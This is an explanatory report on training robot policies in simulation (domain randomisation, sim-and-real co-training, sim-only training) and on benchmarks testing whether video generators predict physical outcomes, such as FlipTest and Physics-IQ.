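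Most floors and robot legs are stiff, so rigid-body physics is good enough to simulate most walking. It is also good enough for picking up and putting down rigid objects, but not for handling cloth, cables or food. Even when the object is rigid, the robot's fingertips may be soft. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real materials deform under pressure, that friction varies with sliding speed, and that a contact can switch between sticking and slipping. Most simulators simplify these effects to save computing time.

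Delay is easier to deal with because it is a property of the robot that engineers can measure. An early success with a four-legged robot relied on a network that used recent motor commands to predict the force the real motors would deliver. This network was added to the simulator so that the policy was trained with realistic motors. The same approach works for robot arms, but arms also have to handle objects that nobody has measured.

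### A grip that depends on friction

Suppose a robot lifts a 0.5 kg block between two fingers. Each finger presses with force $N$, and friction can hold up at most $\mu N$ per finger, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The block stays in the grip if

$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

The block weighs about 4.9 newtons. Each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, or at least 8.2 newtons if it is 0.3.

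A policy trained in simulation only with a friction coefficient of 0.5 may learn to press with 5 newtons. On a real block with a coefficient of 0.3, this grip can support only 3 newtons of the weight, so the block slips, accelerating downward at about 3.8 metres per second squared. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to notice and tighten its grip, the block will have slipped nearly 2 centimetres.

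A developer can use domain randomisation to prepare the policy for uncertain friction, drawing a new friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.5 for each simulated attempt. If the policy can't estimate the value, it must press with at least 8.2 newtons every time to be sure of holding the block. This works on every simulated block, but it would break a real plastic tub of the same weight that cracks at 7 newtons, even if the tub's coefficient is 0.5 and 5 newtons would have been enough.

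The simulator didn't penalise hard squeezing, because the simulated block couldn't break. If it included cracking, the policy with the best average result would press with just under 7 newtons and drop the tub whenever the friction coefficient was below 0.35, which is about a quarter of the range. A policy that started at 5 newtons and tightened only if the tub slipped would lift the same tubs with less risk of cracking them. Below 0.35 no two-finger pinch can work, and the robot would have to support the tub from underneath.

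That better policy has to detect the slip, probably by touch. According to *Physical AI*, simulators are weak at modelling touch because many touch sensors rely on a soft pad deforming, which simulators reproduce only roughly.

### What domain randomisation can guarantee

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a set of physical values $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, from a range that the developer has chosen. The policy makes an attempt under those values and receives a score $J$. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to raise its average score over many draws:

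$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that the values come from. Each value should change as often as it does in reality, so an object's mass stays the same throughout an attempt, while sensor noise changes with every reading.

A short argument puts a limit on how badly the resulting policy can do in the real world. For each simulated world $\xi$, let the loss $L_\xi(\pi)$ be the best score that any policy could reach there minus the score of policy $\pi$. The loss is never negative. The policy with the highest average score also has the lowest average loss. So if any policy has an average loss of $\varepsilon$, the trained policy's average loss is at most $\varepsilon$. If the real world is one of the simulated worlds and comes up with probability $p_{\text{real}}$, then

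$$p_{\text{real}}\,L_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\text{real}}}$$

For example, suppose a policy that tests its grip and then adjusts is trained on ten equally likely friction values and loses 2 points out of 100 on average. It can then lose at most 20 points in the real world. With fifty equally likely values, the limit is 100 points, so there is no useful guarantee. These limits describe the worst case, in which the policy does perfectly at every friction value except the real one. In practice, the loss would be spread across neighbouring values, because they call for almost the same grip.

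The argument assumes that training finds the policy that performs best on average, which nobody can check for a large network. It also assumes that the real world is among the simulated ones, which is false if the simulator treats every tub as unbreakable.

The result also shows why memory helps. A policy that can't remember the last second of an attempt has to use one grip for every friction value, so $\varepsilon$ may be large, whereas a policy with memory can infer the friction from what has just happened and adjust. *Physical AI* describes methods that let legged robots adapt in this way, and notes that their training has to include changes during an attempt, such as a sudden extra load.

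A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but it also makes policies more cautious. If the range in the grip example started at 0.1, a policy with a fixed grip would have to press with almost 25 newtons to be safe. OpenAI dealt with this in 2019 by widening each range only once the policy did well within the current one. It trained a robot hand this way to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In ten trials, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 turns six times and the hardest ones, which needed 26, twice. The cube had sensors inside it, and a conventional program chose the turns.

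The alternative to a wide range is to measure the actual values. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to estimate friction, bounciness and the length of a pendulum from ordinary videos. The average error over seven test cases was 4.2%, compared with 25% for typical values from a language model and 119% for the default settings of the physics engine PhysX. If the same errors applied to the block with a coefficient of 0.5, a policy prepared for a 4.2% error would need to press with about 5.1 newtons, and one prepared for a 25% error with about 6.5. The tub would withstand both forces, but the second leaves little margin.

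The recordings have to include a slip, however, because a successful lift shows only that the friction was high enough.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Many developers co-train their policies on real and simulated demonstrations instead of relying on simulated physics alone. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) on three tasks for a robot arm in a kitchen and three for a humanoid at a table. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each arm task and 20 for each humanoid task. They then built simulated scenes that resembled the real ones without copying them, and used software to turn a few human demonstrations into 10,000 simulated ones per arm task and 1,000 per humanoid task. They also added existing simulated data from other kitchen tasks.

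Average success on the real robots rose from 45.3% to 83.2%, a gain of about 38 percentage points. Much of this gain came from closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain is still about 27 points.

Simulated data also helped with cases that the real demonstrations didn't cover. Co-training raised the humanoid's success rate on unfamiliar objects, such as cups of new colours, from 10% to 80%, and the arm's from 33% to 50%. In another test, the real demonstrations had objects only near the edges of the work area, while the simulated ones had them everywhere. With objects in the middle, co-training raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%.

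These gains depended on the share of simulated training data and the position of the simulated camera. On the humanoid's cup task, the best policy drew 99% of its training examples from simulation, and raising the share further cut success from 95% to as low as 60%. Placing the simulated camera in its default position instead of near the real one lowered success on the same task by 25 points. Most of the tasks involved picking something up and putting it down. Maddukuri and colleagues say that soft objects and liquids remain hard to simulate accurately, which limits the method.

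### Where the gains level off

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied one task in much more detail. A robot arm uses a small cylinder to push a T-shaped block across a table until the block matches a target position and angle. The robot doesn't have to grip the block, but how the block slides and turns depends on friction.

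With only 10 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real attempts, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised successes from 10 of 20 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded every time without simulated data. The results with simulated data are for the best of several mixtures of real and simulated demonstrations, each tested only 20 times, so they probably overstate the benefit a little.

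To study larger datasets, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different lighting and physics from the first. This let them test each policy 200 times. As they increased the demonstrations from the first simulator from 100 to 4,000, the success rate rose and then levelled off. Only adding demonstrations from the second simulator raised this plateau.

They also measured how far the policy's movements were from the correct ones in new examples from the stand-in. This error followed a rough formula:

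$$\text{error} \propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285} \cdot N_{\text{real}}^{-0.587}$$

Doubling the simulated demonstrations cuts the error by about 18%, and doubling the "real" ones cuts it by about 33%. Quadrupling the simulated data therefore reduces the error about as much as doubling the "real" data. This is worthwhile when simulated demonstrations are nearly free, but the error seemed to flatten slightly at the largest amounts.

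Wei and colleagues suggest that simulated data fills gaps in the real data. They compared each movement of a policy on the real robot with the most similar training examples. These were mostly real, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. The closest examples were simulated mainly in situations that the real demonstrations had missed. Once these gaps are filled, more simulated data adds little, and the policy still has to learn from real data how the real block responds.

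### Why perfect rendering made the policy worse

In the same set-up, Wei and colleagues made the two simulators look identical but left their physics different, and success fell slightly. It recovered when they gave the policy a label naming the simulator each example came from. When they made the physics identical too, matching the images improved success.

The grip example shows how this can happen. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.3 in reality, and every demonstration uses the lightest safe grip, the simulated demonstrations show 4.9 newtons and the real ones 8.2. If the images are identical, the policy cannot distinguish the two cases. A policy that averages the two forces will press with about 6.5 newtons and drop the real block. One that picks between them at random will drop it about half the time. If each demonstration is labelled as simulated or real, the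 policy can learn to use 4.9 newtons in the simulator and 8.2 in reality.

The best policies learned to tell real inputs from simulated ones without being given a label, using small differences in the images. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last layer of four policies that had trained on real data, and it correctly identified inputs as real or simulated in 74% to 93% of cases. The best policies still learned a lot from simulation in this task, although Levine worries that a policy that can tell the two apart will learn less from it. The levelling off does fit his view that simulation supplements real data.

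A developer with limited time should probably work on the physics before the graphics, at least for tasks like pushing. Matching the physics of the two simulators improved the policy by 15.5%, whereas shifting the colours of objects did little harm.

### Training on simulation alone

Other researchers use no real demonstrations. *SimScale* (November 2026) reports the strongest recent result, a score of more than 96% on three two-armed tasks. The tasks were putting a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a stand, and putting a phone charger in a drawer.

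Two of the tasks give partial credit, so the score is not quite a success rate. In the mug task, the robot gets half a point for passing the mug between its hands and half a point for hanging it up. A robot that always passed the mug but hung it only 92% of the time would score 96%. Each final policy made 100 attempts per task, using five sets of objects that were not in the training data.

The method varies the shapes of simulated objects. For example, an AI agent searches the internet for pictures of mugs and writes a program that generates mugs of different heights, widths and handle types. Two other agents check that the program covers the usual variety and that its mugs are physically possible. Further agents then adapt one human demonstration, recorded in the simulator, to each new mug. Policies trained with 40 generated objects per task scored about 30 points higher than policies trained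 on 60 real demonstrations, even though the real demonstrations included three of the five sets of test objects.

More varied training objects did not always produce better policies. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, directly designed objects that looked more varied than those from the *SimScale* programs, but many had implausible shapes. Policies trained on GPT-6 Astra's objects scored 43% on average, against 85% for policies trained on the same number of *SimScale* objects. Like choosing too wide a range for friction, training on implausible shapes wastes time on cases that never occur.

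Success in simulation was also a poor predictor of real-world success. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote to perform the tasks worked in simulation more than 95% of the time, but policies trained on the resulting movements almost always failed on the real robot. The programs paused at odd moments and often moved towards an object while the camera on the robot's wrist couldn't see it.

*SimScale* used no real demonstrations but did use real measurements. The researchers weighed parts of the robot arms, checked that the motors could hold the arms still against gravity, and recorded how the joints followed a test movement so that the simulated joints would match. They varied textures, colours, lighting, and the shapes and positions of objects. One of their two kinds of policy also used DINOv3, the vision network pretrained on real images. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report all such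 uses of real data, because "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the real robot.

A 2025 paper on self-driving cars, also titled *SimScale*, describes a different method. It starts from about 100,000 recorded driving scenes, moves the car off its original path in a reconstruction of the street, and generates a safe way to continue. Training on the simulated scenes together with the recordings raised driving scores by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult situations. Because this result comes from driving and combines simulated with recorded data, it does not show whether a robot hand can learn contact from simulation alone.

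Simulated data may also be able to replace real data in pretraining, the broad first stage of training. *Physical AI* reports that a model with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0, pretrained on 630,000 simulated recordings, matched the original, which had learned largely from real robots. The comparison included real-world tasks. The result suggests that simulation can teach general skills, not only single tasks, although such results have been strongest where success depends mainly on objects' shapes and positions.

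### More demonstrations or more worlds

When performance levels off, a developer can add more simulated demonstrations or make the simulated worlds more varied. Gu and colleagues tested both on a task in which a robot stacks one cup on another. With a fixed set of worlds, adding demonstrations helped at first and then made little difference. They then kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and raised the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000 by varying the cups, the layout and the background. Success in 100 unfamiliar scenes kept rising, even when each world had only about one demonstration.

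*Physical AI* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Policies trained on many loose variations of a real scene succeeded in the original scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on one careful copy. A single copy always contains some errors, and a policy can learn to depend on them.

The cup experiment used only one task, and its test scenes also appear to have been simulated. It therefore shows that variety helps a policy cope with new simulated scenes, which is weaker evidence that variety helps in the real world. It also doesn't contradict the results of Wei and colleagues, who increased the number of demonstrations in a single kind of scene.

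Gu and colleagues tested real robots on precise tasks in a separate experiment. They trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations per task, then let it improve through trial and error, either on the real robot or in a simulated copy of the scene. They used the same amount of practice data in both cases and tested each policy 30 times.

| Task | Real demonstrations only | Then practice on the real robot | Then practice in simulation |
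|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Stack cups | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 43% | 87% | 93% |
| Pull out a tissue and wipe the table | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Screw on a bottle cap | 53% | 93% | 93% |

Simulated practice did at least as well as real practice on every task, including three that depend heavily on contact. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the simulator offered a wider range of starting positions. The simulated copy had to be accurate in the details the task depended on. A rival method reconstructed the gears without teeth, and practising with those left success at 40%, slightly below the rate before practice. The tissue task, which involves a soft object, had the lowest success after practice, both on the real robot and in simulation.

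These results are encouraging, but the policies had already learned from real demonstrations how to attempt each task. The results support practising in simulation more than replacing real data with it.

### Tasks that would test the physics

Pots, mugs, chargers and cups are mostly stiff, and a robot can usually grip them harder than necessary, so a skill can work on them even if the simulator had the friction quite wrong. Success at these tasks is weak evidence that simulated training will work for fruit, plastic bags, wet plates or thin tubs.

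A more demanding experiment would use real objects whose weight, friction and strength the robot can't see and nobody has measured. Researchers would train separate policies with 0, 20 and 200 real demonstrations per task, and in each case raise the number of simulated worlds from 100 to 100,000. If the policies with no real demonstrations eventually matched the others, simulated physics would be enough for those tasks. If they levelled off lower, as in the pushing study, the difference would show how much real contact adds.

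A policy has to succeed about 300 times in a row before a tester can be reasonably confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Each *SimScale* policy made a third as many attempts per task. The tester should also count damage, such as a cracked tub, as a failure, because a robot that squeezes too hard can still get full marks for putting a pot on a cooktop.

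## Whether video generators predict what physically happens next

Unlike a simulator, a video generator contains only the physics it learned from footage. Researchers test how much it learned by giving it the start of an event and checking whether its continuation shows the right outcome. This section covers tests of generators as their developers released them, and the next covers generators that researchers retrained on rendered physics.

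### Nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes

A uniform box that sticks out over the edge of a table falls if its centre is past the edge and stays if it isn't. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipTest, a benchmark built from tipping points like this one. The pictures in one pair differ only in the position of a 20-centimetre cube, whose centre is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first picture and 2.9 centimetres past it in the second. A video generator that starts from each picture should show the cube staying in the first video and falling in the second.

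The benchmark has 300 such pairs from 25 tasks. Ten tasks use scenes built in the physics engine MuJoCo, such as a ball that may or may not fit into a pipe. The other fifteen use photorealistic everyday scenes, such as a ring about to drop over a post. Each of 11 generators produced one video per picture, guided by a short text that named the possible outcomes. Two vision-language models then judged which outcome each video showed. A pair counted as solved only if both judges saw the correct outcome in both videos.

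Choosing each outcome at random would solve a quarter of the pairs, and always showing the same outcome would solve none. The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. The other ten averaged between 5.7% and 14.3%.

The 25% baseline is slightly too high, because videos the judges disagreed on counted as wrong. The judges agreed on about 86% of videos, so choosing each outcome by coin toss would have solved roughly 18% of pairs, about the same as the best model.

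The generators usually showed the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, rather than guessing at random. Among pairs whose videos the judges could read clearly, the two outcomes matched in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. No generator solved any of the 15 pairs with the cube, although the cube's position differed by up to 9 centimetres between the two pictures, nearly half its width. The generators were also told in the text for that task that the outcome depended on how far the cube overhung.

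When a generator did show two different outcomes, it had them the right way round in 307 of 362 cases for real scenes. For simulated scenes the figure was 60 of 102, which isn't much better than chance.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether these changes of outcome had anything to do with the tipping point. They rendered groups of four pictures separated by equal steps. For example, the box might overhang by 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of its width. Only the middle step crosses the halfway point, so only that step should change the outcome. For each model they calculated

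$$\text{selective sensitivity} = P(\text{outcome changes} \mid \text{crossing step}) - P(\text{outcome changes} \mid \text{other steps})$$

A model that never changes its answer, or changes it at random, scores 0. All 11 generators scored between −0.07 and +0.07, too close to 0 to distinguish from it. A vision-language model that was given the same pictures and answered in words scored 0.46, changing its answer at 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others.

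The most fine-grained test used 30 closely spaced versions of each scene on both sides of the tipping point, where the share of videos in which the event happens should jump from 0 to 100%. For the three video generators tested, the share differed by at most 6 percentage points between the two sides. It stayed flat even at the extremes, where a box stands safely on the table or hangs far over the edge. Uncertainty about the exact position can't explain this, because it would blur the jump near the tipping point but leave the extremes correct.

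### Reading the scene, working out the outcome and drawing it

A video generator has to perceive where things are, predict what will happen and draw it. Luo and colleagues separated these steps by comparing systems that had to do only some of them.

| System | What it had to do | Real pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Read the picture, work out the outcome, draw it | 31.3% |
| The same generator with the outcome in its prompt | Draw the outcome | 86.7% |
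| A vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon | Read the picture, work out the outcome | 87.3% |
| An agent running on Gemini 4 Argon that measured the picture with its own code | Read the picture precisely, work out the outcome | 93.3% |

When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash solved 73.7% of all pairs and 60.7% of the simulated ones, so it can usually generate the right event when told what it is. If it also interpreted images as well as the vision-language model, it should solve about 76% of the real pairs without being told the outcome (0.873 × 0.867), but it solves fewer than half that many.

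The agent's advantage was greatest close to the tipping point. Across the fine sweeps, the vision-language model judged 74.2% of the pictures correctly, but only 38% of those nearest the tipping point. The agent got more than 99% right, with three mistakes in 480. Also giving an agent a physics engine changed its answer in 4 of 761 cases, so the physics in these tasks is easy once somebody has measured the scene.

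The pictures therefore contain enough information to predict the outcome, but the generators don't use it. The theorem about watching and acting can't explain this failure, because the quantity that decides the outcome is visible, unlike the weight in the cups example.

Luo and colleagues blame the training objective, arguing that predicting the next frame doesn't force a model to extract the exact state of a scene. This fits LeCun's complaint that pixel prediction teaches a model little about how the world works. However, a falling box and a resting box fill different pixels, so the objective does reward the right outcome in principle, and something must weaken that reward.

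Captions are one possible cause. Developers usually train generators on clips paired with descriptions of what happens in them, so a generator can take the outcome from the text and rely less on the picture. The large improvement when the prompt states the outcome fits this explanation. Another possibility is that ordinary footage seldom contains two nearly identical scenes that end differently, in which case the problem would lie in the data after all.

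The comparison with the vision-language model can't show which of these explanations is right, because the two models differ in their training data as well as their objectives. Vision-language models are trained on a lot of text, including explanations of why things topple. FlipTest also didn't include a latent predictive model such as V-JEPA 2, which would be the natural test of LeCun's alternative.

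Bigger and newer generators did little better. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super solved 13.7% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano. A version of the open model Wan2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning scored 14.0%, the same as the original. These results are discouraging for OpenAI's expectation that scaling would turn generators into simulators, but they aren't a proper test of scaling, because the models differ in much more than size and two of them solved only a few more pairs than the others.

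### Accidents that became routine

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested video generators on real accidents. For *Dreaming in Distribution*, they collected 1,487 clips of falls, spills, cooking mistakes and other mishaps. An annotator marked the moment in each clip after which the accident was unavoidable, and the generators received only the footage up to that moment. That footage might show, for example, a child running along a pavement and starting to stumble. Human raters then compared a sample of the generated continuations with the real footage.

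In a second condition, an AI agent built on a multimodal language model watched the same early footage, but not the accident, and wrote a warning of what was about to go wrong. The generator received this warning in its prompt.

| Generator | Same event, no warning (human raters) | Same event, with warning (human raters) | Same event, no warning (machine judge) | Same event, with warning (machine judge) |
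|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 3.8% | 5.7% |

Without a warning, the generators tended to return scenes to routine activity. For one clip, continuations without a warning showed ordinary movement beside a table, while those with a warning showed a backward fall. The overall rarity of accidents doesn't fully explain this tendency, because by the marked moment an accident is by far the most likely continuation, and a good predictor would show it.

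Wan-2.7's improvement supports the explanation that generators can draw events they fail to predict, though the estimate is rough (95% interval 46% to 78%). The other three improved much less, which suggests that a warning alone isn't enough. Some warnings may have been wrong, and a fall is harder to draw than a walk. Peddi and colleagues point out that Wan-2.7 redraws the whole clip, whereas a generator that only adds frames to the end must continue movements that already look routine.

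Some of the failures may come from how little footage the generators are given. Cosmos3-Super is designed to continue from only the last fifth of a second, in which a stumble may look much like a stride. A longer input might reduce such failures without any change to the training data.

### Measuring the physics in a video

FlipTest checks which of two things happens, while other tests check whether the motion itself is right. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the motion in videos from eight generators. Each generator made four videos for each of 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension, 1,280 videos in all. Software tracked the objects and checked whether the measurements obeyed the relevant law.

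A generated video has no known scale, so Gao and colleagues chose relationships in which the scale cancels out. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed $v$, the greatest height and the distance travelled are

$$H = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The speed and the strength of gravity cancel out. Software can measure both lengths in pixels without needing the ball's intended size.

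ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 got the best overall score, 57.76 out of 100, and the weakest of the eight got 18.81. These numbers aren't the share of tasks that a model got right. Most measurements earn partial credit according to

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where $e$ is the error and $a$ is a tolerance for the task. In a task that compares pendulums of different lengths, the tolerance is 0.20, so an error of 20% earns half marks and an error of 5% earns 80%. The physics counts for 85% of the total, and the rest depends on whether objects persist and the video stays coherent. If coherence is too low, the physics earns nothing. Only 57% of videos in the hardest group of tasks passed this check, so some of the low scores reflect objects that vanished or changed shape.

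The results for single tasks are more informative than the total. All eight generators scored above 93 on connected containers, where the water should settle at the same level, a stable arrangement that needs little motion. On the free-fall task, every video passed the coherence check, but the average score was 26.6 because the balls fell smoothly but with the wrong timing.

Two tasks with melting ice show how a generator can be right for the wrong reason. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the water level doesn't change when it melts. If a stone is frozen inside, the level drops, because the sunken stone displaces only its own volume of water, less than it did while the ice held it up. Seedance scored 95.6 on the plain ice task and 15.0 on the stone task, and none of the eight generators earned any physics marks there. A generator that always kept the water level constant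 would produce this pattern.

### Comparing generated video with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ is the best-known test of physics in video generators. To build it, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*) staged 66 small events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each from three angles. A generator receives the opening of a video and has to produce the next five seconds.

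Every event was filmed twice, because even a real experiment never repeats itself exactly, and the similarity between the two takes was set as the top score of 100. One measure is how much the areas with movement overlap. The overlap was 0.678 between two real takes and 0.204 between the best generator's videos and the real ones, or 30% of the overlap between real takes.

The best of eight models had an overall physics score of 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, even though its videos looked the most real. When a vision-language model had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time with Sora's videos, barely better than guessing. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models, so looking real was poor evidence of physical accuracy, at least among the models of that time.

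Scores have risen a lot since then, and by 2026 the record on the original benchmark was 62.6, according to *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026). This rise is the best evidence in this section for the optimists, although part of what the benchmark measured wasn't physics. Rädsch and colleagues audited the benchmark and found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. In 59 videos, the recording contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a tool withdrawing after dropping an object, and generators lost marks if they didn't reproduce it.

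Rewriting the prompts, removing the stray movements and giving every video equal weight changed the order of six current models considerably. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Wan2.2 fell from first place to third, partly because the stray movements had raised its old score.

Better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's Physics-IQ score, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they stopped it from moving the camera. Physics-IQ compares pixels, so it penalises a moving camera heavily even if every object behaves correctly. The lower score therefore underestimated what Sora 2 could predict. But no model in the audit scored close to a second recording of the same real event.

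Physics-IQ can also reward a generator that ignores the details of the scene, because it scores each video separately. A model that always shows a row of dominoes falling completely will score well on rows that do fall completely. FlipTest detects this by requiring the model to generate both outcomes.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about real scenes

In FlipTest, every generator did better on real scenes than on simulated ones, by 7 to 26 percentage points. In *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark with 400 videos of simple mechanics, all 11 models did better on simulated scenes. Three generators were tested in both.

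| Generator | FlipTest, simulated | FlipTest, real | *Apple-π*, simulated | *Apple-π*, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 3.3% | 24.7% | 0.310 | 0.224 |
| Wan2.2 with reasoning training | 5.3% | 22.7% | 0.394 | 0.352 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 0.208 | 0.146 |

Differences in what counts as "real" in each test explain most of the conflict. FlipTest's real scenes often contain familiar clues to the outcome. In one task, a paintbrush either carries paint or is clean, and a model only has to recognise paint to predict whether the stroke will leave a mark. In FlipTest's simulated scenes, the only clue is a length or an angle.

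The real and simulated halves of FlipTest also contain different tasks. Where the tasks overlap, the generators did only slightly better on real scenes. On average, they solved 4.5% of the real pairs with an object at the edge of a desk and none of the simulated pairs with a box there. The real average is higher mainly because the real half includes easier tasks, such as deciding which of two cups will fit inside the other, where the generators solved 52.7% of the pairs.

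*Apple-π* removes most of the familiar clues by using only spheres, cubes, cylinders and cones as moving objects, in both real and simulated videos. Its first frames are labelled with values such as the mass of a ball or the slope of a ramp, and models have to copy these labels, isolate the objects and pick the right formula as well as generate the motion. *Apple-π* attributes the drop in performance on real scenes mainly to real lighting and backgrounds, which make the objects harder to isolate and follow, since the physical laws are the same in real and simulated scenes.

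Real scenes can therefore help a generator by offering familiar clues and hinder it by being visually messy, and the two benchmarks differ in which effect is larger. Neither result measures how much rendering a scene worsens a generator's predictions. Measuring this would require filming and rendering the same objects in the same positions.

### Machine judges and edited photographs

FlipTest relies on machine judges, which make mistakes. When Luo and colleagues labelled 600 of the generated videos by hand, one of the two judges matched their labels on 79%. If that judge were equally accurate on all videos, even a perfect generator would solve only about 62% of pairs. The best generator solved 73.7% when the prompt stated the outcome, so the judge must be more accurate than 79% on clear videos. Some of the remaining failures may be misreadings, so the true share of events that generators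 fail to draw could be smaller than a quarter.

Misreadings can't explain the main result, because the judges scored the videos in nearly the same way whether or not the prompt gave the outcome. Only one judge, instead of two, scored the videos made with the outcome in the prompt, but this matters little. With one judge, Gemini Omni Flash's original score on real pairs would have been 34.7% instead of 31.3%.

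The accident study gives a stronger reason for caution about machine judges. Its judge ranked Wan-2.7 first, as the human raters did, but scored that model's improvement at 0.9 percentage points, compared with 48 from the human raters. Peddi and colleagues had chosen this judge as the best of 18 candidates, yet it was less accurate than a rule that always answers "different outcome". A study that used only this judge would have concluded that warnings hardly help.

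Measuring physics with software is better than judging it by eye or with a model, but it also has limits. Animations that obeyed the physical laws exactly scored an average of 97.5 out of 100 from the software in the physics exam, so it works when objects are easy to track. On generated videos, the software ordered pairs the same way as a human rater 52% of the time, compared with 43% for a vision-language model that scored the videos directly. Two human raters agreed with each other only 57% of the time. People evidently find it hard to say which of two flawed videos is more physically realistic, so agreement with people can't be the only standard.

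Another problem is that only 59 of FlipTest's 300 "real" pictures come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or artificial stills, so nobody observed what happened next. The correct answer is clear for a book that an editor has slid past the edge of a desk, but a small error in perspective could make it unclear for a leaning stack of books. The measuring agent solved only 60% of the pairs with leaning stacks, compared with all of the pairs with an object at the edge of a desk.

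Editing might also leave traces that a vision-language model could use to guess the answer. This is unlikely to matter much, because the agent did even better on the simulated sweeps, which contain no edits and whose outcomes the researchers could calculate. Those sweeps are the strongest evidence that the pictures contain enough information.

The physics exam has a related weakness, because its first frames were made by an image generator. Gao and colleagues refined the images and prompts by hand until the intended experiment was clear, but the results still show how video generators continue artificial images.

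### Separating the objective from the data

An easy first step would be to train a simple formula to estimate the position of the box from a generator's internal numbers, as Tan and colleagues did for stiffness. If the formula works, the generator has the position but doesn't use it when it draws the future. If it doesn't, the position is lost earlier, perhaps when the generator compresses the picture.

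Finding the cause would take training several copies of one network on the same footage, changing one thing at a time. One copy would learn in the usual way, and another from captions that describe the opening scene but not the outcome. A third would predict summaries of future frames, as in LeCun's design, with a small added part to turn the predicted summary into an outcome. A fourth would learn in the usual way but with extra clips of events near their tipping points, which a physics engine can produce in any number.

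The test should use tasks absent from the training data. Each pair should exist both as a filmed event with a known outcome and as a rendering with the same measurements. Generating ten videos per picture instead of one would distinguish an uncertain generator from one that ignores the scene. People should judge at least a large sample of the outcomes.

If the second or third copy solved most of the pairs, the problem would be the training objective, and developers could keep the footage they have. If only the fourth did, ordinary video would contain too few of the events that teach a model where outcomes change, and rendered data could supply them. If all four failed even with much more footage, that would be evidence for the critics' view that a model has to act to learn what follows from a scene.

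## Whether physical laws learned from examples extend to new cases

Nobody outside the companies knows which events appear in a commercial video generator's training data, so its mistakes are hard to trace to a cause. Some researchers instead make training videos in a simulator. They choose the physical law that governs every clip, and they can test a generator on speeds, heights or lengths that they deliberately left out of training.

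### Moving balls and the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of flat, coloured shapes. One set showed a ball moving at constant speed, another showed two balls colliding, and a third showed a thrown ball falling. The generators received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speed, and drew the rest. Software measured how fast the balls moved.

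Within the training range, the results were almost perfect. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with a small model and 30,000 videos to 0.012 with a model 14 times as large and 3 million videos. The simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010, because measuring speed from pixels is slightly imprecise. When the ball's size or speed lay outside the training range, the large model's error was 0.427. More data did not consistently reduce the error outside that range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

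A ball that nothing pushes keeps its speed. This is one of the simplest laws in physics, and the video generators only had to continue the motion in the first three frames. Generators trained on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 tended to speed slower balls up towards that range. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls moved in both directions, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. The researchers concluded that the generators were copying a similar training example instead of applying a rule.

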